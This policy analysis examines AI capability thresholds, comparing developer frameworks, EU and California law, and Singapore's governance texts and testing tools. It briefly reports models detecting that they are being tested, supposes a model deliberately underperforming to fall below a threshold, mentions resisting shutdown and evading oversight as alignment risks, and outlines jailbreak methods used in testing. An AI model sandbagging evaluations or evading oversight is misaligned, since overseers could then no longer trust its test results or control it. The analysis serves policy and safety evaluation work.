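Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice or by other means. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the models, not the products built on them. Signatories promise to set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests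 for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what safeguards they apply. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic handles these duties partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change the *Responsible Scaling Policy* without necessarily changing what it has disclosed under SB 53.

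Both governments therefore require developers to have thresholds but largely let them choose the level. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, since developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. METR has written a template, *Safety and Security Framework*, with sample wording for developers who follow the code. Its sample threshold for hacking is a model that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks of a specified sophistication, but the code lets each developer write its own.

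Rules with this much latitude are still useful because voluntary commitments leave gaps. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025 and listed a framework for only five, with none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one by February 2025. A law with a deadline and a fine could have addressed this without requiring agreement on the right threshold for biological risks.

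Karnofsky suggests that national AI safety institutes publish non-binding guidance on where the tripwires should be and which safeguards should accompany them. Singapore's market is too small to give it the EU's leverage, but Singapore AISI could publish such guidance without a new law or access to unreleased models.

Karnofsky's timetable resembles MDDI's. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He imagined one or two years of voluntary experiments, followed by industry standards and outside audits, with regulation possible after about two years, a period that ended in September 2026. The main difference is that under his plan, companies would use the voluntary years to practise keeping commitments as well as running tests, so that a regulator could later see which commitments were workable.

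### Vague thresholds and unreliable tests

Anthropic has provided some of the best evidence against thresholds. In February 2026, after more than two years of using them, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models come out before such trials finish.

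The usual reply is to act early. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire. Anthropic did roughly this when it applied safeguards to models that might have crossed a threshold. But it removed a fixed sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

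A vague threshold can therefore still make one cautious company act, but it is much less effective as a signal to others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

Tests can also underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour a tester sees is only a lower limit on what the model could do, since someone with better prompts, more tools or more time might get it to do something worse. A model may also do well on a test because it has memorised similar problems, and then fail at the real task.

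Some models can now detect when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment (whether it would behave as its developers intended). This finding concerned behaviour, but the same awareness could also affect tests of ability. A model that deliberately did badly on a dangerous task could appear to fall below a threshold, and its developer would then apply weaker safeguards than it needed.

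These problems affect every policy that relies on tests, including Singapore's. A threshold at least lets a government put the burden of proof on the developer. But developers can rule out less and less as models improve, until every new model triggers the response and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. Safety then depends on the safeguards, which have their own weaknesses. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the guardrails of 19 AI systems.

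### When a company changes its own threshold

The strongest objection is that a developer can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. Casper and Mindermann observe that some companies, which they do not name, recently revised their safety frameworks when models had crossed earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect.

Anthropic made one such revision as it approached a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold, but warned that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it released version 3.0, which moved some of the more demanding safeguards into industry-wide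 recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition".

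Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that if Anthropic's promise had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so.

A smaller change raises similar doubts. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders or employees under the control of a foreign state. It argued that the relevant danger was large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which does not require stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

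Supporters of thresholds can reply that they expected this. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers would need stricter rules than they would write for themselves. He also suggested escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Critics could at least compare version 2.2 with version 3.0 line by line, whereas if Anthropic had only promised to test its models and use good judgement, it could have lowered its standards without anyone noticing.

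That reply is reasonable, but making it means giving up part of the original argument. Deciding in advance was supposed to protect the decision from commercial pressure, and in Anthropic's case the pressure shifted to the rule itself. Someone other than the developer probably needs to control changes to thresholds. California's law provides a little of this control by requiring developers to justify changes publicly, though it does not let the state refuse a change.

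### Where the two positions part

The two sides agree about a good deal. Karnofsky accepts that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, for which it may be best to notice problems and react. Unfair hiring software and unreliable chatbots mostly belong in the second group, so MDDI's approach may well be right for them. For catastrophic risks, the disagreement over Singapore depends on five matters of fact:

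- What do Singapore's texts commit it to? A single passage that attached a named response to a named result would weaken the claim that the government has avoided thresholds.
- What do its tools measure? Testing first can lead to thresholds for severe risks only if somebody builds tests for those risks. Years of work on whether a chatbot gives customers accurate answers would not produce one for biological weapons.
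- Do results have consequences? A company that fails a voluntary test might still lose a contract or have to fix its product, which would give the test some of the force of a rule.
- What did the scientists who met in Singapore agree? If they endorsed thresholds, the government cannot easily present its caution as the scientific view.
- Can Singapore get access to frontier models, and can it do so before release? Without access it would have to take the developer's word, or another government's, that a model was below any threshold it set.

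## What Singapore's own texts say about thresholds

The ministerial statement that Singapore agreed to at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024 and the 2024 Framework, which its government published eight days later, both discuss thresholds for AI models. Neither sets a threshold, but both describe setting one as something governments could do. Singapore has since published guidance on AI agents and on chatbots, in which it could have set thresholds.

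### The invitation in the 2024 Framework

The 2024 Framework is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which the AI Verify Foundation wrote with IMDA. It has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways of showing where an image or a text came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Most of it deals with everyday problems, such as copyright, personal data, deepfakes and who should pay when an AI product goes wrong.

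The passage on thresholds comes under trusted development and deployment, after a list of seven kinds of information that developers might disclose about their models, including training data, evaluation results, safety measures and known risks. IMDA and the foundation compare this disclosure to a food label. They write that developers will have to tell governments more about the riskiest models, such as "advanced models that have national security or societal implications". They conclude that there is "space for policymakers to define the model risk thresholds", above which models would face extra oversight.

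This resembles an if-then rule, because it concerns the model itself and something follows when a model crosses the threshold. But IMDA and the foundation do not give a level, a test or an example of an oversight measure, and they do not say which policymakers should act or by when. The wording is also weak. They say only that there is space for thresholds, whereas they write that policymakers "should foster open dialogue" on copyright and that greater transparency to government "will also be needed".

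The 2024 Framework also differs from a developer's framework in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's thresholds lead to safeguards on the model, such as classifiers and protection against theft. The thresholds in the 2024 Framework would lead to more oversight, which in context seems to mean mainly that the government would learn more about the model. The government would need that information before it could do much else, but having it would not make the model safer.

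Singapore had the idea before the Seoul summit. AGORA's archived copy of the consultation draft, *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), dates from 16 January 2024 and contains the same two sentences, word for word. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Apollo Research and the US Department of Commerce were among those that gave feedback on the framework. The threshold sentence survived unchanged, possibly because it contained no requests or requirements. Just above it, IMDA and the foundation added a line saying that developers of "customised or advanced models" can consider disclosing additional information. The final text therefore provided for a little more voluntary disclosure about advanced models and left the thresholds for later.

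#### Dangerous abilities as a research topic

The 2024 Framework comes closest to the concerns of developers' frameworks in its pages on safety research. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA write there that people's ability to control AI must keep pace with its risks, including "future catastrophic risks". They want researchers to test trained models for new abilities, so that they can detect dangerous ones "such as autonomous replication and long horizon planning" early. A model capable of autonomous replication could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Long-horizon planning means pursuing a goal through many steps over a long period. Both abilities would make it harder for people to stop a misbehaving model.

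The passage does not say who should act, or how, if a test finds one of these abilities. Early detection is useful only if someone acts on it. This omission is not really an oversight, because the passage describes a field of research, but it means the passage cannot count as an if-then commitment.

Singapore's texts say that benchmarks and red teaming "fall far short" of a robust assessment, and that tools for testing dangerous capabilities are lacking. They suggest that a standard approach could include a baseline set of "required safety tests", defined in consultation with policymakers. The evaluations Singapore had already recommended covered matters such as factual accuracy, bias and toxic language. The texts do not mention chemical or biological weapons, and they discuss security mainly in terms of attacks on AI systems, with little about attacks that AI systems might carry out.

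#### Thresholds for incidents and medical accuracy

The word "threshold" also appears in two passages that are not about dangerous capabilities. In one, on incident reporting, IMDA and the foundation call it "key" to define severe AI incidents or to set a "materiality threshold" for reporting them formally. They cite the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within 15 days of learning of it. This kind of threshold applies after harm has happened, whereas a developer's threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards beforehand.

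The other passage suggests that particular sectors may need extra tests, and gives the example of "mandating stringent accuracy thresholds" for medical diagnosis. A better model is more likely to meet this kind of minimum standard, but it is also more likely to cross a capability threshold and need stronger safeguards. A model that improved at biology might pass the medical test more easily and also move closer to Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

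### From model developers to application deployers

IMDA and the foundation ended the 2024 Framework by promising implementation guidelines. In July 2024, less than two months later, Josephine Teo announced safety guidelines for companies that develop generative AI models or deploy applications built on them. These companies would be asked to tell users about the data they had used, their test results and the remaining risks. The guidelines would also set out what to test before release, such as whether a system makes up facts or produces toxic or biased statements.

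The guidelines would be addressed directly to model developers, so they were an obvious place to take up the invitation. But the announcement contained no model risk threshold, and the faults it listed were ones common in chatbots.

The plan's testing and transparency halves seem to have developed separately. The testing half led to a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models, and the transparency half resembles the chatbot guidelines that IMDA published in July 2026. Both are for organisations that deploy applications, so they largely leave out model developers, who were half the audience in the announcement.

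In the chatbot guidelines, IMDA observes that attention worldwide has mostly gone to models, while most consumers experience AI through applications. A small country with few model developers can reasonably work on the part that others have neglected. But guidance for banks and airlines is unlikely to include a threshold for frontier models, so by choosing that audience the government largely settled the question of thresholds without having to argue against them.

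### How safeguards scale for AI agents

Teo announced the framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

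IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes independent planning over multiple steps as one of the usual features of an agent. Less than two years earlier, IMDA had listed long-horizon planning among the potentially dangerous abilities that researchers should detect early. Since nobody had said what would happen if it were detected, a version of that ability could become a normal product feature without triggering any response.

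IMDA describes what an agent can do in two ways. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. An agent might be able to read a database but not change it, or be confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which it cannot affect other systems. Its autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal. An agent that must follow a written procedure has little autonomy, while one told to use its own judgement has more. Autonomy also depends on human involvement, which ranges from approving every action to, at most, checking the records afterwards.

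A coding agent at the low end of both scales can list the files in a directory but needs permission to open one. An agent at the high end browses the web, writes code and releases new features without asking permission.

An organisation should then consider how bad a mistake would be and how likely it is. Mistakes are worse when an agent can access sensitive data, change records or take actions that are hard to undo. They are more likely when it has more autonomy, harder tasks or exposure to untrusted websites. As the risk rises, IMDA recommends narrower permissions, human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and closer monitoring. It prefers limits built into the software, because blocking a tool is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it.

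When MDDI summarised the framework for Parliament in August 2026, it said controls should be "commensurate with the AI system's risks and level of autonomy". It did not say at what level of risk or autonomy any particular safeguard becomes necessary.

#### The if-then rules that companies wrote for themselves

The case studies are more definite. Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, scored every type of internal IT request before letting an agent handle any of them. It asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type of request into one of three tiers:

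| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Password resets | Act without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
| 30 per cent | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10 per cent | Security changes | Nothing |

This is an if-then rule, and IMDA gives several others. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and will permit the higher levels only once that software is in place. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, caps the total its payroll agent can transfer each month, and its hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority.

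IMDA also advises organisations to define alert thresholds, such as an attempt at unauthorised access or too many calls to a tool within a set time, and to decide how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. After a catastrophic malfunction, the organisation should consider shutting the agent down.

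Singapore therefore does use some thresholds. IMDA has published guidance in which a stated event leads to a stated response, including a halt. But these thresholds have different triggers from the if-then commitments in a developer's safety framework. IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as alternative names for action-space, so an agent's capabilities, in this sense, are largely what its deployer allows it to do. Anthropic's capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it.

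Suppose a shop has an agent that can refund customers up to $200 without approval, and the shop replaces the underlying model with one far better at hacking. The agent still has the same tools, instructions and limit, so its action-space and autonomy have not changed. IMDA recommends reviewing an agent after a change of model, and says the change may need a full governance review. But the tests it suggests check whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors, so a dangerous improvement in the model's hacking skill could easily go unnoticed.

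The companies also expect to relax some of their rules as AI improves. Dayos says it will reconsider the ban on its top tier as safeguards are shown to work. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has employees check outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent gets safer and more reliable. Developers' frameworks, by contrast, call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. Both approaches can make sense, since a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes and a more capable one can do more damage if misused.

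IMDA leaves the organisation to make the final decision on whether the remaining risk is "of a tolerable level". This seems fair for a payroll error, where the company bears much of the cost. It is harder to defend when the people at risk are strangers who had no say, which is why Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance for severe risks.

#### Limiting access without measuring ability

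The government applied a similar approach to its own programmers. GovTech, its technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first only GovTech staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools, while the agency built the logging and other controls that wider use would need. By the time of version 1.5, it was starting to extend access to other agencies. GovTech delayed wider access until it had safeguards, but it gave no measurable condition for moving from one phase to the next.

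Access controls have an advantage over capability thresholds. An agent that cannot reach a payment system cannot misuse it, however capable the model is and however poor the tests are. The agentic framework is therefore a better answer to immature testing than anything MDDI has told Parliament.

Limits on an agent work only if the deployer can enforce them and wants to. OpenAI failed to confine the models that hacked Hugging Face, and a deployer with fewer resources would probably find it harder to contain such a model. IMDA's main types of harm are mistakes, unauthorised actions, bias, data breaches and disruption to connected systems, all of which an honest company would want to avoid. But somebody who wanted an agent's help with a cyberattack would give it as much access as possible.

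### The chatbot guidelines and "universal safety thresholds"

IMDA returned to thresholds in its next set of guidance, the *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026) dates to 20 July 2026. IMDA writes that universal safety thresholds "may be impractical" because risks vary widely across applications and contexts. It says companies that deploy chatbots should at least state their own safety commitments, so that the public can hold them to a clear standard.

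This argument is convincing for chatbots. An airline's customer service bot might give the wrong baggage allowance, while a companion app might encourage a lonely teenager to depend on it, and no single pass mark would make sense for both. The argument is much weaker for frontier models, because a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is a property of the model, even if the safeguards around it differ between products. IMDA was writing about applications and did not claim otherwise. The sentence does not withdraw the 2024 invitation, which was about models, but it suggests that the agency had little interest in taking it up.

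The main recommendation is a "chatbot info card", a page in plain language that covers four areas:

- what the chatbot can and cannot do;
- how safe and reliable it is;
- what happens to users' data;
- how to report a problem.

Each area needs at least one substantive statement, and IMDA gives "we take safety seriously" as an example that would not count. The deployer should update the card when a change meaningfully affects users, such as a switch to a model that reasons very differently. According to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026), Teo compared the card to a medicine label. Like her comparison to aviation, this leaves out the regulator, because a medicine generally needs official approval before anyone can sell it, while the guidelines involve no approval.

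Developers' safety frameworks also involve publishing commitments and letting outsiders judge them. But IMDA does not ask deployers to say what they will do if a chatbot falls short of the commitments. Deployers can describe in words how effective their safeguards are, without publishing scores. If they build on another company's model, they also do not have to vouch for details they cannot verify, such as that company's internal safety testing.

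This exemption is reasonable for an airline, but IMDA's own examples of general-purpose chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app, and the companies that offer them also make the models. These companies already have the results of their dangerous-capability evaluations. IMDA could have suggested that they link from the info card to a safety framework, which would take almost no effort. IMDA's non-exhaustive list of common risks covers harmful content, younger users, advice on matters such as health and law, emotional dependence, and errors in professional settings, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

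Google, Meta and the banks DBS and OCBC were among the companies planning to introduce the cards within 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for GenAI chatbots*. By mid-2027, readers should be able to see whether Google's card mentions its Frontier Safety Framework.

### What Singapore agreed to in Seoul

Singapore made its most specific statement about thresholds jointly with other governments, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries, including Singapore but not China, agreed to it, as did a representative of the European Union. The 16 companies had made their own commitments at the same summit a day earlier.

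The ministers wrote that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They aimed to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, in France. The UK co-hosted the meeting, and its government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this joint work on thresholds as a main result.

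Unlike Singapore's own guidance, the statement names the dangers. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model that might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, obtaining or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These risks are close to those in Anthropic's policy.

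The ministers also listed criteria for judging a model's risk: its capabilities, limitations, tendencies, safeguards, foreseeable uses, deployment contexts and reach. These overlap with the three factors MDDI gave Alex Yeo two years later, but MDDI did not mention capabilities, which the ministers had listed first.

Another sentence is hard to reconcile with testing first and deciding on rules later. In it, the ministers acknowledged the need for better science and more data, and "at the same time" the need to turn what they knew into "proactive measures" on dangerous capabilities. Singapore therefore agreed that gathering evidence and taking measures should go on together.

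This committed Singapore to very little, since the text has no legal force and "plan" and "ambition" are weak words even for an international statement. The ministers limited their role in promoting outside evaluations to models developed in their own countries, which for Singapore means hardly any frontier models. But they also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of deploying and using frontier AI within their borders. That role applies to Singapore as much as to the United States, so Singapore's lack of large developers does not fully exempt it.

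The 27 governments do not seem to have produced joint proposals on thresholds by the French summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The summit's closing declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI and set no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Singapore was one of many participants and cannot take much of the blame. The European Union later required thresholds from developers, but under its own law.

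Singapore also joined a smaller agreement in Seoul, which led to more follow-up work. On 21 May 2024, it joined ten other parties in a statement on cooperation in AI safety science, according to the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The statement led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which launched that November with Singapore as a member and began joint testing exercises. At the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the threshold proposals, Singapore announced more work on testing.

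### The texts against the six components

The table below shows how far each of the five texts covers the six components of a developer's safety framework. "Present" means the text spells out the component for severe risks from AI models. "Mentioned" means the text refers to the component without spelling it out, or has a version only for applications and less extreme harms. The entries for the July 2024 guidelines are based on what Teo announced.

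| Text | Risk domain | Threshold | Evaluation | Required response | Delay or halt | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Framework | Mentioned: national security, autonomous replication | Mentioned: "space" to define them | Mentioned: tests for dangerous capabilities are lacking | Mentioned: "additional oversight measures" | Absent | Mentioned: third-party testing and accreditation |
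| July 2024 safety guidelines | Mentioned: false, toxic or biased output | Absent | Mentioned: tests before release | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Agentic framework | Mentioned: errors, data breaches, disruption | Mentioned: alert thresholds that deployers set | Mentioned: tests of the agent's work | Mentioned: approvals and limits on access | Mentioned: halting a running agent | Mentioned: a case study with an outside tester |
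| Chatbot guidelines | Mentioned: harms to consumers | Mentioned: universal ones "may be impractical" | Mentioned: evidence that safeguards work | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: the public can compare conduct with commitments |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Present: chemical and biological weapons, evading oversight | Mentioned: a plan to identify them | Mentioned: criteria and outside evaluations | Mentioned: "appropriate mitigations" | Absent | Mentioned: outside evaluations of domestic models |

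## What Singapore's testing tools measure

MDDI's argument for waiting depends on better tests, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have worked on since 2022. They have released two software toolkits, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, and two guides called starter kits. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is for companies whose products run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind a chatbot. The other kit, from October 2026, is for companies that deploy AI agents. A company that used all four would learn a lot about whether its product was accurate, fair and hard to trick, but very little about whether the model inside it could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

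### AI Verify's checklist and technical tests

AI Verify has a checklist about the company and technical tests for the model. The checklist, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth (including social and environmental well-being).

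Under each principle, the AI Verify Foundation lists outcomes a company should reach, processes for reaching them, and evidence that would show it had done so. One outcome is that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". The company checks whether it has a process for this and records its evidence. After completing the checks, it can generate a summary report. These process checks can establish that a company tests its product, but a company could complete them by carefully recording poor results.

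The current checklist, which the foundation updated in 2025, covers both generative AI and what IMDA calls traditional AI. Traditional AI means systems that classify or predict, such as a model that scores loan applications. The software version of the checklist covers only generative AI. The foundation has also mapped the checklist to American and international frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, so a company may be able to reuse its evidence abroad.

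The technical tests cover only fairness, explainability and robustness, and the foundation built them for traditional AI. For the loan model, a fairness test might compare how often it wrongly rejects men and women. An explainability test might show how much weight it gives to income, and a robustness test might check whether its answers stay reliable when some of the data is wrong. In 2023 the toolkit could not evaluate LLMs, but by January 2026 IMDA said that the bias tests also work on LLM applications. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *AI testing and governance framework* that companies can show the resulting reports to customers and others. For the other eight principles, including safety, AI Verify has only the checklist.

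### Extreme risks in the 2023 catalogue

Singapore's first survey of tests for LLMs, the AI Verify Foundation's discussion draft *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (October 2023), included tests for dangerous abilities. The foundation sorted published tests into five categories: general capabilities, abilities in particular fields (such as law), safety and trustworthiness, extreme risks, and undesirable uses.

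The foundation took its list of extreme risks from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper that Toby Shevlane led at DeepMind. The list is divided into dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping to develop weapons, and alignment risks. Alignment risks concern whether a model would tend to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by seeking power or resisting shutdown.

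The foundation found tests for five of the ten dangerous capabilities it listed: offensive hacking, acquiring weapons, situational awareness, autonomous replication, and persuasion. It found none for the other five, which included deception and long-horizon planning, or for any of the alignment risks. The only entry for hacking and weapons was the GPT-4 system card, which describes OpenAI's own testing but isn't a test that others can run.

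#### How the baseline left them out

The foundation also recommended a baseline, a minimum set of tests for every LLM before release. It derived the baseline from AI Verify's principles, starting with seven that it considered relevant to developing and testing models. It then dropped four:

- explainability, because nobody can reliably explain why an LLM gives a particular answer;
- reproducibility, because a creative-writing tool should not give the same answer every time;
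- human oversight and security, because they mostly concern how an organisation runs its systems.

That left robustness, fairness and data governance, which the foundation turned into five attributes to test:

| Attribute | What the tester wants to know | A recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the model cope with unexpected or hostile input? | DecodingTrust |
| Factuality | Does it give true answers? | TruthfulQA |
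| Bias | Does it rely on stereotypes or treat groups differently? | Bias Benchmark for Question Answering |
| Toxicity | Does it produce hateful or abusive text? | RealToxicityPrompts |
| Data governance | Does it repeat private or copyrighted training data? | Questions about a set of Enron emails |

The baseline includes no extreme risks. The method made this likely, because the seven principles that the foundation started with did not include safety, where severe harm would most naturally fall. The foundation did not explain that choice. But it gave a good reason for treating extreme risks separately, agreeing with the DeepMind paper that only frontier models need tests for them.

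For frontier models, the foundation wrote that "additional evaluations are necessary", and mentioned larger cyberattacks and the loss of human control. It said developers "should always ascertain" whether a model might pose such risks, and if so should use the latest tools to detect them. This is more direct than anything in the 2024 Framework, and it came seven months before the Seoul summit. But it sets no threshold, and the foundation did not say what a developer should do after detecting a dangerous ability.

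Another difficulty is the foundation's definition of a frontier model, which it borrowed from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The definition requires a frontier model to exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, it no longer covers a model once that model is one of the existing ones. A developer could apply it before a release, but it would be almost useless to anyone in Singapore who wanted to test a model already on the market.

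The catalogue also identified two large gaps in the field: too few tests for frontier models, and too few suited to particular industries, languages and cultures. Most existing tests used English and Western ideas of what was offensive. IMDA has mostly worked on the second gap. In January 2026 it was developing five benchmarks, on Singapore's law, general facts about Singapore and about Southeast Asia, and harmful or illegal content in each. These are sensible priorities for a small multilingual country, because an American developer is less likely to write a good test of Singapore law, but none of the five would help anyone decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous to release.

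### Running a test in Project Moonshot

Project Moonshot is free, open-source software for testing LLMs and the applications built on them. IMDA launched it in 2024, and the AI Verify Foundation has developed it further. The foundation described the beta version as a combination of benchmarks, red teaming and testing baselines.

In the current release, the company starts a test by giving Moonshot an endpoint, an address where other software can send questions to the company's application and receive answers. The answers reflect the whole product, including the company's instructions to the model, the documents the product can search, and any filters. This matters because the same model might reveal a customer's address in one product and have no access to it in another.

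The company then chooses its tests. According to IMDA, the first batch suits applications that answer questions, and the benchmarks cover four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. Moonshot sends each question to the application and passes the response to an evaluator, which scores it. The evaluator can be a simple rule, such as checking whether the answer matches the correct one, or another LLM with instructions on what to look for.

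The company can also use automated red-teaming agents and adapt them to its product. As IMDA describes it, an attacking LLM writes a prompt, a score measures how close the response came to breaking the rules, and the attacker revises the prompt and tries again. This can reveal weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss, especially ones that appear only after several conversation turns.

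The company can start any combination of tests with a single command, and can set them to run automatically whenever it changes the application. Moonshot saves the results in a file, which the company can use to produce a summary report for managers or auditors. The checklist for generative AI is a separate program that the company can run alongside Moonshot.

An earlier version had a web interface and gave grades. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses a data disclosure test as its example. The user selects the test set, chooses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, decides how many prompts to send and receives a grade from A to E. Someone had to decide which scores deserved an A, so the grades were at least a step towards a common standard. IMDA's description of the current release mentions scores and reports but not letter grades.

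#### Why two scores may not be comparable

A Moonshot score depends on the user's choices. For a safety benchmark called AIluminate, the foundation recommends an evaluator that misses fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives it considered. Users can choose a different evaluator, or use the same questions to measure something else, such as how often the application refuses to answer. They can also run only part of a benchmark to save money.

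IMDA warns that LLM judges may give the same answer different scores on different runs, score longer answers higher, and miss the same subtle problems as the application they are judging. It therefore advises companies to have human experts check a sample.

This flexibility is useful to a company that wants to improve its product, but MDDI would need comparable results before it could put a score into law. Two companies could both report that 97 per cent of their chatbots' answers were safe, yet have used different questions, judges and definitions of "safe". IMDA hopes for more standardised tests and eventually public rankings of applications, but it lists both as future work.

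### The starter kit for applications

IMDA published a draft of the first starter kit in May 2025 and invited comments until 25 June, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. The foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* confirms that the draft covered the same four risks as Moonshot. The final version, from January 2026, added bias in decision making and renamed data disclosure "data leakage". It drew on comments from more than 60 companies and on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested real products.

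The five risks lead to quite different tests:

- For hallucination and inaccuracy, testers ask questions with known answers. They can break a long answer into single claims, then count how many are correct and how many of the necessary facts are missing.
- For bias in decision making, they compare results for different groups, or change one detail, such as a job applicant's sex, and see whether the recommendation changes.
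- For undesirable content, they measure how often the application produces hateful, illegal or forbidden material, and how hard it is to make it do so.
- For data leakage, they try to extract confidential information such as customer records.
- For adversarial prompts, they try to override the application's safety instructions, for instance through role-play, coded text or a harmful request hidden inside a long puzzle.

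Testers should also check that an application remains helpful, because a chatbot could avoid leaking data or offending anyone by refusing every question. IMDA does not recommend a general benchmark for bias, since a bank and a university would define a fair decision differently.

#### Identify, test and assess

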